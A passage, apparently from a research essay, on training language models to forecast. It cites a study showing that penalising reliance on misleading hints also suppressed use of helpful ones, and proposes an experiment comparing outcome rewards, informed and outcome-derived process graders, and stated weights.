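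Penalising a model for following bad cues may not teach it which cues are good. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examined training meant to stop models from following misleading hints about the answer to a question. The training reduced their use of helpful hints at least as much as their use of misleading ones. A rubric that penalises reliance on rumours could similarly make a forecaster ignore reliable reports.

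The experiments on people are a good reason to give models correct information about a task when someone has it. They give little support for grading a model's reasoning, which is a different kind of feedback and may work or fail for different reasons.

### An experiment to decide the question

A fair test has to separate the effect of grading the process from the effect of the grader's extra knowledge. Researchers could create a forecasting task with three cues, known weights and a partly random yes/no outcome. They would give the cues invented names so that prior knowledge couldn't help, then train copies of one model on the same cases in four ways:

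- **Outcomes:** a Brier reward based on each event, without dividing by the standard deviation.
- **Informed grader:** a process reward from a grader that has the correct weights.
- **Stated weights:** training text that explains the correct weights, with no grades.
- **Outcome-based grader:** a process reward from a grader whose weights come from a regression on the same events that the first copy received.

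The researchers should train several copies by each method, since results can depend on how the random events turn out. They would then test every copy on new cases without feedback. A regression on each copy's forecasts would measure matching and consistency. Because the researchers know the true probabilities, they could also measure each forecast's error against those instead of against the outcomes, which depend partly on luck.

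The most important comparison is between the outcome-based grader and the outcomes, because both start from the same information. If the grader led to better forecasts than the outcomes did, grading the process would be valuable in itself, and the argument from people to models would reach the right conclusion. If only the informed grader led to better forecasts than the outcomes, the benefit would come from its knowledge. Comparing the informed grader with the stated weights would show whether models learn more when that knowledge is given as grades or as text.

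Repeating the experiment with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases would show whether any advantage disappears as the number of outcomes grows. Researchers should also test curved relations between cues and outcomes, and a grader and training text that both give one cue too much weight. People could do the 100-case version with equivalent feedback. If the four kinds of feedback ranked differently for people and models, that would be direct evidence against using results from one to predict results for the other.
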